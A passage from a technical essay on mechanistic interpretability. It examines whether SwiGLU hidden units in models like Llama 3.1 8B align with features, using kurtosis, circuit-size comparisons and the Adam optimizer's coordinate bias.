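| Linear | any | 9 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 17 |
| Swish | 1 | 22 |
| ReLU | any | 18 |

Multiplying the gate by the linear branch already gives the hidden activations much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and Swish makes them heavier still. So the roughly Laplace-shaped histogram that Liu and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B isn't evidence that the gate's nonlinearity aligns features with the hidden units. They don't try to explain the shape, though they mention that multiplying a random normal vector by an independent random normal matrix gives a generalized Laplace distribution.

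We also can't use kurtosis to identify which of several equivalent sets of units is the right one. In a bilinear layer whose units share an output column, we can apply the same rotation to the gate rows and the value rows without changing the layer's function. If the old gates and values were independent standard normal variables, the new ones are too, so their products again have a kurtosis of 9. Both sets of units would look sparse next to random directions in hidden space, which have lower kurtosis because they are sums of many products.

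Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured much larger values than any in the table, so training must contribute something else. Unequal unit sizes would be enough to explain the difference. If 1% of the units in a bilinear layer were ten times as large as the rest on every input, the kurtosis would rise from 9 to about 230, which is within the measured range. Those units would not have to represent anything specific.

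### Circuits made of hidden units

Circuit size is more informative than kurtosis because it depends on how the units affect the model's output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that control whether Llama 3.1 8B continues a sentence with a singular or plural verb.

They estimated each unit's effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then kept the units with the largest effects, set the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference remained. They also did the reverse, setting only the selected units to their averages to see whether the difference disappeared. About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

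Circuits made from the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs had to be about 100 times as large as those made from hidden units. Circuits made from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few learned directions, were about the same size as those made from hidden units. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

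This is the best evidence here for aligned features, because circuits built from directions trained to be sparse weren't much smaller than circuits built from the model's own units. But it covers a narrow grammatical task, and using about 200 units for one singular–plural distinction is still far from one unit per feature.

Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units work better than output coordinates because the elementwise nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. But the outputs aren't a rotation of the hidden vector, since the output projection in Llama 3.1 8B combines 14,336 units into 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. The comparison therefore shows that the units work better than those coordinates, but not that they work better than other directions in hidden space. Even with a linear gate, the elementwise multiplication would be nonlinear.

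To estimate each unit's effect, their method ignores the gate's curvature by treating the sigmoid factor in Swish as a constant for the given input, which makes the layer bilinear. They tested the finished circuits on the original model. The curvature may have shaped the units during training, but the researchers didn't need to model it to find small circuits.

One could easily compare the hidden units with rotated directions by inserting QuaRot's rotation before the output projection and searching for circuits among the rotated coordinates. If the units carry the relevant quantities, these circuits should be much larger than those among the original units. To test whether Swish matters, one could repeat the search in a model with linear gates, such as the bilinear version of TinyLlama that Pearce and colleagues trained.

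A circuit search can also select units because of their size, even when they don't help explain the task. In further experiments with the instruction-tuned model, Arora and colleagues removed 12 units by hand because those units appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many text positions. They describe the units as always active and not useful for understanding a particular task. Units like these would raise the crest factor and kurtosis of the hidden vector.

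### Adam as a rival cause

Even if the hidden units aligned with the network's features better than every alternative, the cause might be the training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's updates separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, so it can favour the coordinates in which the weights are stored even if the loss doesn't.

Suppose two weights, one from each of two hidden units, have gradients 3 and 1. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam again takes steps of equal size in both coordinates. In the original coordinates, that second step is proportional to (1.41, 0), so only the first weight changes. Ordinary gradient descent would move the weights in proportion to (3, 1) in both cases.

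*From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, an optimizer that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, so the averages no longer follow the stored coordinates. This sharply reduced the kurtosis of the models' hidden states (the vectors passed from layer to layer) and almost eliminated their outliers. The result supports Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's suspicion, based on their own experiments, that Adam gives the residual stream a privileged basis. Whether Adam has the same effect on the hidden units of a SwiGLU layer is a separate question, because the multiplication and the gate also act on those units one at a time.

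*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) applies a similar idea to a network's inputs by comparing training on original and rotated data. For hidden units, one would rotate the optimizer's running averages across the units without changing the architecture. Another option would be Muon, an optimizer that updates whole weight matrices. Lau and Su explain that rotating the rows or columns of a gradient matrix rotates Muon's update in the same way.

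Some alternatives to Adam would not work as controls because they also treat the hidden units as special. For SwiGLU layers, Lau and Su also propose updates that normalize each hidden unit's gate and value rows separately. These updates respect reorderings of the units but still depend on which directions the units represent. They improved the loss in models built like Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, but we can't infer from this whether they changed how closely features align with the hidden units.

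One could separate the causes by training the same model with all four combinations of gate (Swish or linear) and optimizer (Adam or one that doesn't favour the stored coordinates). If alignment fell when Adam was replaced, whether the gate was Swish or linear, Adam would be an important cause. If alignment were equally strong in all four models, multiplication would be the likely explanation. Alignment could be attributed to the Swish nonlinearity only if it fell when linear gates replaced Swish under the optimizer that doesn't favour the stored coordinates. The measure of alignment would need to ignore the arbitrary scale of the value rows, and the comparison would need to include other sets of gate and value rows as well as random directions.
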